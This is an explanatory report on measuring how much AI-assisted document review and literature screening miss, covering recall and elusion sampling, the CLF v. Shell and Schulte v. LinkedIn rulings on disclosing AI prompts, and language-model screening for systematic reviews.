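Keeling, Mangum and two other Redgrave lawyers had already tested aiR for Review on a closed client matter, a company's response to a regulator's subpoena. The prepublication version of their paper, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, gave 89% recall and 85% precision. The final article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision.

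The researchers tuned the prompt on two batches of 50 documents. In the first batch, the tool's coding differed from the original attorneys' coding six times, and the lawyers who settled the conflicts upheld the tool's coding in five. In the second, they upheld it in four of ten conflicts. The tool relied too heavily on industry terms in both batches, so the researchers revised the prompt each time. They then ran it on 1,600 emails and attachments, which took about 35 minutes. Two attorneys who had led the original review coded all 1,600 to supply the reference answers.

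The tool flagged 469 of the 559 responsive documents. Of the 90 it did not flag, it had rated only 10 "not relevant". Another 69 were among the 368 documents it rated borderline, 2 were among those it called junk, and 9 were among the 16 on which it returned an error. Counting the borderline documents as flagged raises recall to 96.2% and cuts precision to 58.4%. A firm could have people review those 368 documents and find most of the responsive ones the tool missed, reading about five documents for each one found. The 16 errors also need human review, since more than half of those documents were responsive.

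Precision was 85% in the subpoena study and 29% on the Mallinckrodt papers. Much of the difference comes from prevalence, since about 35% of the subpoena documents were responsive, compared with 7% of the Mallinckrodt sample. A filter with the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the subpoena study would reach a precision of only about 45% at 7% prevalence. The harder legal test probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

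With 559 responsive documents, the margin of error on recall is about 3 points, much narrower than in the Mallinckrodt study, but the reference answers are weaker. The two attorneys reviewed separate parts of the sample, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed. They were told not to defer to the tool's predictions, which is a looser safeguard than hiding the predictions. Both studies also come from the same firm and use the same product, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

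The same article reports where the tool failed. Before the test, the authors removed about 6% of the documents, which had no text, too little or too much. When the lawyers asked for documents on an issue confined to 2023, the tool found all 17 but also flagged 76 others, because it received each document's text but not its date field. It did so badly on the company's workpapers that the authors stopped after a first sample. The extracted text did not show whether someone had ticked a checkbox, and the cover pages that explained each paper to human reviewers were separate files. These faults came from what the software passed to the model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A stronger model would still not detect a tick that is missing from the text.

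### How the team's own check reached 100%

The Mallinckrodt reviewers had checked their work in the usual way, with an elusion sample. They drew a random sample of the documents nobody had opened and looked for responsive ones. They found none, and the software reported 100% recall. The expert sampled the whole collection and estimated the same review's recall at 64%.

The 100% comes from the usual formula for estimating recall from elusion. If the sample contains no responsive documents, the formula estimates that none were missed and gives 100% recall, however many the reviewers found. Forrest points out that the formula assumes reviewers correctly coded every document they read. But of the roughly 120 documents per 1,000 that the team coded as responsive, the expert agreed on 47. The software would have counted all 120 as successes. It would also have left the responsive documents that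 reviewers opened and wrongly rejected out of the calculation, because they were not in the pile it sampled.

Those rejections probably explain most of the shortfall. If the unread pile really held almost nothing responsive, reviewers had opened nearly all of the 26 responsive documents that the workflow lost and had coded them wrongly. Keeling and his co-authors explain the two figures this way. They add that the classifier treats each wrong code as correct in its next round of training. A reviewer who rejects a responsive email therefore trains the software to rank similar emails lower, and some may end up in the pile that nobody opens.

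An elusion sample could in principle catch wrongly rejected documents, but only if its readers apply the test better than the reviewers did. They may apply it worse because, as Forrest notes, people who know that every document comes from the reject pile may be biased towards rejecting it again.

The Redgrave paper attributes the 64% to this team and its set-up, not to active learning in general. Cameron accepts this and concludes that a check has to cover the people and the software together. Jeremy Pickens, a specialist at the legal services company Elevate, made a similar argument in an August 2026 debate about a study of the two methods. According to Elevate's summary (2026), he thinks sampling and measurement matter more than the choice of technology.

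### What a sample of 1,500 turns up

Even with perfect readers, an elusion sample of ordinary size gives an imprecise estimate. In the worked example of 100,000 documents, the filter left 95,000 unflagged, of which 150 were relevant. A random sample of 1,500 unflagged documents would contain 2.4 relevant ones on average. The table shows how often each count would occur and the recall a party would then report if its reviewers had correctly coded 680 documents as relevant. True end-to-end recall in the example is 68%.

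| Relevant documents in the sample | Chance of this result | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 100% |
| 1 | 22% | 91% |
| 2 | 26% | 84% |
| 3 | 21% | 78% |
| 4 | 12% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 64% or less |

The party would report at least 73% about nine times in ten, and a perfect score about one time in eleven. Lawyers commonly accept 70–75% as adequate for technology-assisted review, so a search that falls short of that standard would usually appear to meet it.

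Chance explains the spread in the last column, but nearly every figure is too high because the sample comes only from the unflagged set. It can't reveal the 170 relevant documents that reviewers read and failed to recognise. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the estimate would settle on 82% (680 divided by 830). A confidence limit doesn't correct it either. If none of the 1,500 sampled documents is relevant, the upper 95% limit on the elusion rate is 0.2%, or 190 missed documents in the unflagged set, which would put recall at 78% or better, still above the true 68%.

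If reviewers also code some irrelevant documents as relevant, the reported figure rises further, because each one counts as a success. If they wrongly kept 300 in the worked example, the formula would give 980 divided by 1,130, or 87%.

### Sampling all three piles

The remedy is to draw the sample from the whole collection, including documents that reviewers have already coded, and give it to someone who doesn't know how anyone coded them. Redgrave did this with its expert. It removes the blind spot but makes the recall estimate less precise, because when few documents are relevant, few turn up in the sample. A random sample of 1,500 from the worked example would include about 15 relevant documents and estimate recall to within 24 points. To get within 5 points, the expert would need about 335 relevant documents, which would mean reading about 33,500, a third of the collection.

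In the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Aron Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing one random sample from all the documents, whatever mix of methods the party used. Their worked example is more favorable than most because prevalence is 25%, so a sample of 1,600 documents contains 400 responsive ones and the margin of error on recall is about 3 percentage points.

Stratified sampling is more economical, because it draws separately from each pile. Forrest illustrates it with a hypothetical collection of five million documents:

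| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Coded not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never opened | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A party that samples only the last pile divides 250,000 by 330,000 and reports 76% recall. If it uses all three samples, it divides 225,000 by 605,000 and gets 37%. Most of the drop comes from the documents in the middle row, which reviewers had read and rejected. In the 100,000-document example, Forrest's 3,000 readings would measure recall to within about 12 percentage points, compared with 17 for 3,000 documents drawn at random.

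Forrest chose his error rates to illustrate his point, but O'Halloran and colleagues found gaps of similar size in a real case, an Irish lawsuit over the failure of a large insurer. It involved claims of about US$1 billion and more than 300 million documents, and the team tested two active-learning tools on 169,000 of them. Ten barristers, paid at commercial rates, worked in pairs on ten groups of document requests. They reviewed every group twice, once with each tool, with a gap between the two reviews so that they would remember less. With both tools, they stopped when fewer than 5% of documents were responsive in three successive batches of 200.

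An independent reviewer then coded a blind sample that included documents the barristers had already read. For one of the tools, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's, the team also ran the elusion test that the provider recommends. In the five comparisons he lists, the elusion test gave 94% where the broader sample gave 65%, 91% where it gave 55%, 89% where it gave 69%, 67% where it gave 42%, and 40% where it gave 24%. O'Halloran and colleagues call the assumption that first-pass coding is accurate "pure fiction".

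Grossman and Cormack co-authored the study and the winning tool was their own, so their ranking of the tools calls for some caution. The gap between the two tests is harder to attribute to that interest, since both measured the same reviews with the same tool. US judges have since ordered samples from all three piles in litigation over insulin prices and over Uber, and in July 2026 one judge treated aiR for Review as ordinary technology-assisted review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026).

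### The expert who changed ten answers

Sampling everything makes the result depend on whoever codes the sample. After finishing his blind review, the Redgrave expert looked again at 151 documents that he had coded not responsive and the AI had flagged, this time with the AI's rationale and citations. He changed 10 to responsive, moved 6 to borderline and left the other 135 as they were.

Keeling takes this as evidence that the AI found documents the expert had missed. He argues that the expert was not deferring to the AI, because the expert kept his first decision in most cases, and that a tool is useful if it points a specialist to the right 10 documents. Cameron replies that the test cannot show whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert judged whether the new answers were right. In his view, the study observed automation bias in real conditions,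 and the result was presented as a selling point.

Each reading casts some doubt on the headline result. If the AI corrected the expert, his blind coding had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents (12%), so the reference for the whole study was incomplete. If the AI persuaded him, a fluent rationale can change an experienced lawyer's judgement on about one close call in ten, and using the tool as a second lens for human reviewers, as Keeling suggests, would bring that influence into live cases.

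The second look was also one-sided, because it covered only documents that the AI had flagged and the expert had not. Any change of mind could only help the AI. Accepting all 10 changes raises its recall from 88% to 89%. Nobody rechecked the roughly 770 documents in the sample that both had coded not responsive. If another expert found 1% of those responsive, the AI's recall would fall to about 81%. Nobody showed the expert the AI's reasons for rejecting the 9 documents that only he had coded responsive, to see whether he would change his mind.

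Cameron proposes running the test in both directions, with an independent expert above the first. A fuller design would need two more controls. Some documents should go back to the first expert without any AI rationale, because people change their minds on a second reading anyway, which might account for several of the 10 changes. Others should go back with an equally polished rationale for the wrong answer. A panel that never sees the AI's text would decide which answers were right. The expert was being corrected if he moved towards the panel's answers when the rationale was sound and kept his own answer when it was not, but he was being persuaded if he moved about as often in both cases.

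The experiment would have to be larger than Redgrave's. If a plain second reading changed 5% of answers and a reading with the rationale changed 10.6% (the rate of 16 in 151), researchers would need about 360 disputed documents in each group to detect the difference reliably.

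## Shell's documents: an expert witness who read what a model selected

Redgrave could measure its two searches because the firm had every document and every coding decision. A party to a lawsuit usually doesn't have those records for the other side's search and may have to ask a judge for them. US federal judges ruled on two such requests in 2026. A judge in Connecticut ruled that an expert witness's team must disclose the prompts used to select the documents she read, but a judge in California ruled that a company need not disclose error estimates for its document search.

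The Connecticut case began in July 2021, when the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), a New England environmental group, sued Shell Oil and related companies over a fuel storage terminal on the New Haven waterfront. CLF alleges that the operators broke two federal environmental laws by failing to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms. In February 2025, the parties agreed to drop two Shell companies from the suit, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*. The case is now named after a remaining defendant, Equilon Enterprises, which trades as Shell Oil Products US.

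CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to describe what Shell knew about these risks and when. Her report drew on files the defendants had handed over in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

### A sieve without a complete log

Oreskes and her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, discussed which subjects to look for, including sea-level rise, and Kaurov ran the searches on a Microsoft cloud server. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, according to the lawyer Kelly Twigger's account of the dispute, Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). CLF says the searches produced lists of Bates numbers, the identifiers that lawyers stamp on documents in litigation. Oreskes testified that she read every document the AI identified and that it generated nothing in her report.

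In the same deposition, in September 2025, she described using "AI as a sieve" to find "all the documents that could be relevant to a particular question". She could confirm that the listed documents were relevant by reading them, but not that the lists were complete, because that depends on the documents the model set aside.

Her report disclosed the use of AI and listed search terms and their frequencies. She served it on 8 May 2025 according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), or on 1 May according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). CLF dates Kaurov's AI work to March to July, so some of it apparently came after the report. In August, CLF told the defendants that nobody had stored the "experimental prompts". Kaurov declared in December that he had used prompts and outputs "interactively"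 and had not preserved a complete log. By June 2026, CLF maintained that no log existed in any form.

### The magistrate judge's order

On 23 December 2025 the defendants asked the court to make CLF disclose the prompts and outputs, or penalise it for not preserving them. Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish heard the dispute on 14 May 2026 and ruled on 18 May in a short docket entry. Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* reproduces most of the entry. Farrish rejected CLF's argument that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery. "An expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery", he wrote, and Oreskes's methodology included the way her team had narrowed the defendants' documents to a working subset.

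CLF also relied on an August 2024 agreement in which the two sides had promised not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications", and argued that prompts were notes. Farrish replied that an agreement must be "quite clear" before a court will use it to block relevant evidence. The agreement did not mention AI, and he did not find it clear that a prompt is a note.

CLF's remaining argument was that it had nothing left to disclose, because Oreskes had used "search terms", not prompts, and it had already handed over the terms. Judges normally accept a party's word that it has no more material unless the opponent has solid evidence to the contrary. Here the evidence was Kaurov's own declaration, where he wrote of "prompts".

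The argument about search terms is also technically weak. A keyword engine looks for a string of characters, and anyone with the same documents can repeat the search exactly. GPT-4o instead takes an instruction containing the search term and classifies each text by whether it fits. Twigger gives the example of an instruction to review a document, report whether it discusses sea-level rise and output a list of document numbers. CLF had disclosed the terms, but not the rest of the instruction or the changes Kaurov made along the way.

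Farrish ordered CLF to revise its written answers by 1 June, either disclosing the prompts and queries the team had used or stating, after a diligent search, that it had no more. CLF could face sanctions if that statement later proved untrue. Farrish did not find that more prompts existed, and his instructions did not cover the model's outputs, which the defendants had also requested.

### The district judge's second ground

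On 1 June CLF took its objection to the district judge, Vernon Oliver, who suspended the order two days later while he considered it. As Mayer Brown recounts, CLF argued that Farrish had applied the general test of relevance when a narrower rule governs experts, and that the one precedent he cited did not concern an expert. It also argued that the defendants had moved too late and had asked for the prompts only informally, without the formal requests that a court can enforce. Twigger thought the argument about informal requests was the most likely to succeed. The defendants answered that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026).

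Oliver overruled every objection. Minerva26 notes that CLF had answered the informal requests in September 2025 with signed objections, none of which concerned how the requests had arrived. A district judge may overturn this kind of ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so upholding it doesn't necessarily mean Oliver would have made the same decision himself. But he also added a ground of his own, based on Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires an expert's report to state each opinion and the basis for it. He held that the prompts a team uses to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of that basis.

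Under Farrish's reasoning, the expert's side must disclose the prompts if the opponent asks for them, while under Oliver's it must disclose them with the report. Some opinions depend on the prompts more than others. A memo proves what its author wrote, however the historian found it, but a statement that Shell's staff generally expected flooding, or that nobody planned for it, also depends on the documents she did not see.

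*Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026) describes Oliver's order as 13 pages long and dated 20 November 2026. Minerva26's timeline gives the same date, but its heading lists 6 and 11 November as the signing dates. In both accounts, CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

CLF may still answer that no records survive. Twigger argues that CLF would first have to ask Microsoft, whose service may keep prompts and outputs for a time to monitor for abuse. If Microsoft has nothing either, CLF could face a separate claim that it failed to preserve evidence. Farrish's order also covers interrogatories, which are written questions that call for information as well as documents, so the defendants' best source may be what Kaurov remembers.

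### What the prompts alone can show

With the prompts, the defendants could check whether the instructions matched the question Oreskes set out to answer. A request for documents that "discuss flood risk" would select a different set from one for documents that "show the company knew of flood risk". Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) adds that prompts can expose the expert's assumptions and any mismatch between what the expert told the AI to do and what the expert says the documents show. A prompt's wording can also be damaging by itself. In a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, an expert defending the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to write his report. His prompts included an instruction to show that 3M was "0% at fault" (Koebler, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, 2026). Oreskes used AI to select documents, not to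 write, so her prompts are unlikely to be as revealing.

A neutrally worded prompt can still produce a skewed selection. Suppose that 1,000 of the defendants' documents discuss sea-level rise. Staff treat it as a threat to plan for in 600 and doubt or dismiss it in 400. A model given a neutral prompt finds 540 of the first group but only 180 of the second, perhaps because the doubts tend to appear in passing in long engineering reports. Of the 720 documents the historian reads, 75% treat the rise as a threat, compared with 60% of the original 1,000. Recall is 72%, within the range lawyers commonly accept. Neither the prompt nor the recall figure would reveal the imbalance.

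The defendants can check for such an imbalance more easily than most, because the documents are their own. They could pick 100 documents that doubt the threat and 100 that accept it, then count how many of each appear on the model's lists. In the example, they would expect to find about 45 and 90. Without the lists, they would have to run the search again from the prompts and might get different results.

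| Record | What the defendants could do with it | What they still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Compare the wording with the expert's question and findings | Which documents the model returned |
| Prompts, model version and settings | Run the filter again on the same documents | Whether the original run gave the same answers |
| Lists the model returned | Look up any document they think important | How much the filter missed overall |
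| Lists and a blind-coded sample of rejected documents | Estimate the filter's recall | Why it missed a particular document, without the prompts |

Even if the team had kept every prompt, a rerun would not settle whether the original run had missed a document. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, and the same version can give different answers when run again. If a rerun missed an important memo, Oreskes's side could reply that the original run had found it and that she had read it and thought it unimportant.

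### LinkedIn's search

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a proposed antitrust class action, LinkedIn was searching its own files for documents to hand over. It planned to apply 25 search strings to the files of 19 people and then use Relativity's aiR, the tool that Redgrave tested, to decide which matches were responsive. The plaintiffs wanted aiR to read all the files. They also asked for elusion estimates and the number of human reviewers.

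On 30 June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. She treated generative review as a form of technology-assisted review, so the rules the parties had already agreed for such tools applied. LinkedIn had met them by making disclosures, including whether it used a training set, whether the tool made the final decisions and how people checked its work. She held that a party may use search strings to narrow a collection before such a review unless the other side shows that the strings are deficient. The plaintiffs had objected only to using strings at all, and she told the parties to discuss the specific strings. She also held that a court will order "discovery on discovery", or evidence about how the other side searched, only if the requesting party points to a specific deficiency in what it has received. Arnold & Porter reports that the plaintiffs had pointed only to the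 size of the collection.

Without this rule, either side could demand the other's error rates on suspicion alone, and many lawsuits would gain a second dispute about searching. But the rule makes it hard for the plaintiffs to show a deficiency, because the evidence lies in documents they have never seen. They would have to find it indirectly, for example in a reply to an email that LinkedIn never produced, or a month in which a busy manager apparently wrote nothing.

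The plaintiffs would have learned little from the figure they were refused, as Redgrave's elusion test showed. An elusion sample from aiR's rejects would also have excluded everything that the 25 strings had already removed. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want error metrics to write them into the discovery protocol before the search begins. At that stage, the plaintiffs could have negotiated for a blind sample of the whole collection. Courts do not always refuse such checks, as the orders in the insulin and Uber cases show.

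### Searching for documents and supporting an opinion

The two rulings are compatible because the searches had different purposes. LinkedIn's search determined what it would hand over, and nobody was offering the search as evidence. CLF wants the court to accept Oreskes's opinions, so her opponents are entitled to test how she reached them. They had also filed a motion to exclude her testimony, and her method bears directly on that motion.

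Who wrote the prompts also matters. Courts are likely to protect prompts written by a party's lawyers as work product, since they can reveal legal strategy, according to the May article by Arnold & Porter. Favro, in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*, notes that Farrish did not weigh privilege, work product or the cost of disclosure, and warns against applying the order to a party's search for documents to produce. Mayer Brown has doubts about the order even for experts, calling its precedent thin and suggesting that prompts may resemble an expert's communications with a research assistant. That comparison has some force, but an opponent can ask a human assistant why he put a document aside, whereas the only way to question a model's choice is to run it again.

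The rulings did not favor the side that most needed the information. Shell's side won disclosure even though it already had the whole collection and could look for missing documents itself. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* were refused, though they can see only the documents that LinkedIn's filter lets through. An independent measurement would be their only direct evidence of how much the search missed.

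### Records for reconstructing a selection

To reconstruct how an expert's reading list came about, a team would need to keep:

- the identifier of every document that it gave the model, and of every file that it left out or could not read
- the full text of each instruction, with its date and the reason for any change
- the model's version and settings, and the way the software split long documents
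- the model's answer for each document, including rejections and errors
- the rule that turned those answers into a reading list
- the documents that the expert then read, and those she relied on

The dates would show which of Kaurov's runs came before the report. The answers for rejected documents would let someone sample those documents later. Mayer Brown warns of heavy burdens if opponents can demand every discarded experiment, but the log would be small. If each entry took 200 characters, a run over 100,000 documents would fill about 20 megabytes. Separating exploratory runs from those that shaped the reading list would take more effort, unless the team labelled each run at the time.

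Confidentiality can discourage people from keeping such records. The defendants had also complained that uploading their confidential files to an outside AI service broke a court order, but the two sides settled that point in April 2026. Such complaints give a team reason to choose "zero data retention", under which the AI provider does not store prompts or outputs. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors investigating companies to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo creates no new legal duties and does not govern civil discovery, but its question about other evidence also applies to Kaurov's work. He could have saved a log on the cloud server that already held the documents, which CLF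 says was rented solely for this lawsuit.

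## Research abstracts: screening studies for systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that bears on a question, using a method they set out beforehand, and combine the results. They therefore make a claim about completeness, whereas Oreskes could vouch only for the documents on her lists. Reviewers search databases with broad queries, screen the titles and abstracts, and then read the full text of the records that remain. Nearly all of the records are irrelevant. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, of which an average of 2.94% met the criteria.

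### Two readers and the cost of a miss

Guidelines ask at least two people to screen every title and abstract independently and to settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person. A screener working alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). If two such screeners err independently, both miss the same study less than 2% of the time. In practice, their errors probably overlap more than that. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* found that 10.76% of 329,332 decisions by 85 people were wrong, including decisions to let irrelevant records through.

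Using a second reader to screen studies is expensive. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) reports that a review takes from six months to well over a year and can cost more than $100,000, and screening can take months of that time.

A missed study can change the answer, because many reviews pool their results in a meta-analysis. The simplest kind weights each trial by its precision:

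pooled effect = Σ(d / SE²) ÷ Σ(1 / SE²)

Here d is a trial's result and SE is its standard error. Suppose three small trials of a drug find that it lowers blood pressure by 4, 3 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 2. A fourth, larger trial finds no effect, with a standard error of 1. The large trial counts four times as much as each small one.

| Trials in the review | Pooled fall in blood pressure | 95% interval |
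|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.3 | −0.2 to 2.8 |
| Large trial missed | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Smallest effect missed | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 |

Recall is 75% whether screening misses the large trial or a small one. Missing a small trial hardly changes the review's result, but missing the large one makes the drug appear effective when the full evidence is uncertain.

### Ranking the records and deciding when to stop

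In the oldest of the three designs, people decide which studies to include, and software orders their reading. ASReview, an open-source tool, does this with the same kind of active learning that Redgrave's contract reviewers used. The classifier excludes nothing by itself, but everything still unread when the reviewers stop is excluded. They have to decide when to stop without knowing how many relevant studies remain.

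Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 ASReview screenings on five finished reviews whose relevant studies were already known. To find every relevant study, a reviewer would have had to read an average of 2.9% of the records in one review and 76.9% in another. A rule such as "stop after 40%" would therefore waste effort in the first and miss studies in the second.

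Another stopping rule has reviewers screen a random sample, estimate from it how many relevant studies the collection holds, and stop once they have found a target share of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how this rule would perform on 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, with a sample of 1,000 and a target of 95% recall. The estimate is too low 48% of the time, so reviewers stop too early. In 29% of cases the estimate is so high that they never reach the target and read every record. The rule works as intended in the remaining 23%.

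The most popular rule of thumb is to stop screening after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. Suppose reviewers have found 40 relevant studies, and 10 more are scattered among 5,000 unread records because the classifier has not learned to recognise them. Recall is then 80%. The chance that the next 50 records contain none of the ten is about 90%, and for the next 200 it is about two in three. Like a low elusion rate, a long run of irrelevant records shows only that relevant records are rare in the pile, as they were before screening began.

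In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests on 21 datasets, stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the work on average but missed the 95% recall target in 39% of runs. In simulations by Kempny and colleagues, the longest gap between two relevant studies averaged about 100 records in one review and 900 in another. They also describe a published review of 35,353 records in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, leaving about 32,500 unread. The reviewers found more relevant records among the unread ones when they checked the reference lists of the included studies.

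### A statistical rule

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replace the run of irrelevant records with a test. The reviewers assume that they have not reached their target and stop only when the evidence makes this unlikely. They leave the ranking aside and draw records at random from the N that remain unread. After n draws, of which k were relevant, they calculate the smallest number of relevant records the pile could have held at the start of sampling if recall were still below target:

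K = ⌊S/T − A + 1⌋

S is the number of relevant studies found so far, A the number found before sampling began and T the target recall. The brackets mean rounding down. They then work out the probability of drawing k or fewer relevant records from a pile that held K of them, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If that probability is below 5%, they stop. When k is zero it is roughly

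p = (1 − n/N)^K

One of the test datasets, from a computer science review, has 5,999 records, of which only 47 are relevant. When the ranking had surfaced 45 of them, 5,029 records were still unread. K is then ⌊45/0.95 − 45 + 1⌋, or 3, so the reviewers must rule out that three or more relevant records remain among the 5,029. That takes about 3,180 random draws without a relevant record, or 63% of the unread records. If one turns up, K rises to 4 and they have to read about 75%. A medical dataset with 240 relevant records among 4,108 takes less reading. At 95% recall, K was 13 with 3,369 records unread, and about 690 draws without a relevant record would be enough, though reviewers are likely to get such a run only if they have already found nearly everything.

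A less laborious version of the stopping rule treats the latest stretch of ranked records as if it were a random sample. This errs on the safe side as long as ranked records are at least as likely to be relevant as random ones. It saved 17% of the work on average and missed the target in under 1% of runs. Stopping reliably saved less than half as much work as stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Because the rule makes no assumption about the classifier, a bad classifier increases reading time but doesn't cause reviewers to miss studies.

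The test assumes that screeners recognise every relevant study they see, the same assumption behind Redgrave's 100%. If a lone screener misses 13% of relevant studies, 95% recall by this test is really about 83%.

Some reviewers care less about how many relevant studies they find than about the pooled result. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends tracking how much the pooled estimate changes as studies are added. Screening should stop only after at least 15 relevant studies have been found and the change is less than half the error the review can tolerate. In the blood pressure example, the estimate could have looked settled at 3.0 after three trials, before the fourth changed it.

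### A model in place of the second reader

In the second design, one researcher screens every record, a language model screens the same records against the written criteria, and a second researcher sees only the records on which the first researcher and the model disagree. Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming literature screening*, tested 18 models in this role on three finished medical reviews. A record passed only if the model marked every inclusion criterion as met. On average, the second researcher's reading fell by 92% in a review of 4,662 records, 88% in one of 1,741 and 40% in one of 66. Across individual models and reviews, the reduction ranged from 33% to 93%. The first researcher still reads everything, so in the largest review the team's total reading falls by about 46%.

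These percentages are simply the share of records on which model and researcher agreed, so they mislead in the same way as accuracy when relevant studies are rare. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, went back to the full counts, which Delgado-Chaves and colleagues had published. Three of the models on the largest review, with 172 relevant records, came out like this:

| Model | Relevant found | Relevant missed | Wrongly included | Accuracy | Cost |
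|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma:7b | 0 | 172 | 0 | 96.2% | 1,720 |
| llama3-Athene:70b | 47 | 125 | 82 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| llama3.1:8b | 82 | 90 | 281 | 91.8% | 1,181 |

The last column counts a missed study as ten times as bad as a wrongly included one. Madeyski and colleagues offer this ratio as plausible but expect each review team to set its own. Ranking the models by accuracy gives the opposite order to ranking them by this weighted error. Across all three reviews, 46 of the 54 runs missed more than half of the relevant records. In another study of 9,695 software engineering papers, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant evidence. The best model by a correlation measure that allows for chance missed 43.9%, and the best by a version of that measure that gives extra weight to misses missed 5.8%.

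In the design that Delgado-Chaves and colleagues propose, a second researcher checks any study that the first researcher includes and the model rejects, so the model's misses alone do not lose evidence. But if the first researcher misses a study, only the model can bring it back. With gemma:7b as the second reader, the workload would drop by 96%, but none of the first researcher's misses would be caught. If the first researcher misses 13% of relevant studies and errors are independent, a model with llama3.1:8b's recall of 48% would leave about 7% lost, and one with 95% recall would leave less than 1%. The study took the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so it could not show how many human misses the models would have caught.

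Newer models find many more of the relevant studies, with exceptions. Kataoka and colleagues ran Gemini 3.0 Flash on five public datasets and got recall of 94% to 100%. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports recall of at least 90% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 on five other reviews, but as low as 77% for Qwen 2.5. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review, two locally run Llama models reached 67.5% and 80%. Most of these models are small or older, chosen because they are cheap to run over thousands of abstracts, so the figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

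High recall brings many false alarms. Precision in Kataoka and colleagues' tests was 2% to 15%. In a review with 3,000 records, 30 of them relevant, a lone screener might miss four. A model with 96% recall and 5% precision would flag about 580 records, and the screener would have to reread some 550 exclusions to recover those four. That is less than a fifth of the 3,000 records a second human screener would read. *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)*, a 2026 review of research on physical contact between people and robots, used small models this way after one person had screened everything, and recovered 39 relevant papers.

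### Two models and a person for the disagreements

In the third design, two models judge each record independently. Their decision stands if they agree, and a person decides if they don't, so most of the abstracts are never read by a person.

Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, used AI filtering for a live review of software that analyses students' comments on their teachers. A DeepSeek model and a Mistral model each read the title and abstract and answered six questions, keeping a record if any answer was yes. Among 1,105 records with abstracts in the pool marked for inclusion, 802 stayed in automatically and 303 went to a person, who dropped 223. A second person then labelled a random sample of 221 from the same 1,105. Because these records had already been marked for inclusion, the sample can show how many irrelevant studies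 were let through, but not whether both models had rejected a relevant one.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues use three models from different developers and accept a decision only when all three agree. To test the models first, several people screen 10–20% of the records and agree on the answers. If the models do badly against those answers, the team goes back to manual screening. On six datasets the three models agreed on 57% to 85% of abstracts, and recall on those abstracts ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. As with the cancer registries' accepted reports, these recall figures leave out the cases that went to people. At the lowest recall, the models unanimously rejected about one in seven of the relevant studies they agreed on, and nobody would have looked at those again.

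The design depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose 100 studies are relevant and each of two models misses ten. If the misses are unrelated, the models share about one, and the 18 that only one model misses go to a person. If they share eight, those eight are lost and only four go to a person. The second pair of models agrees more often and saves more work, but loses eight times as many studies.

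Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, show that models share mistakes. They compared models with human screeners on six software engineering reviews. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. They sorted the 108 disagreements by cause. In 49, a model had rejected a paper that people kept, and in the other 59, a model had kept a paper that people rejected.

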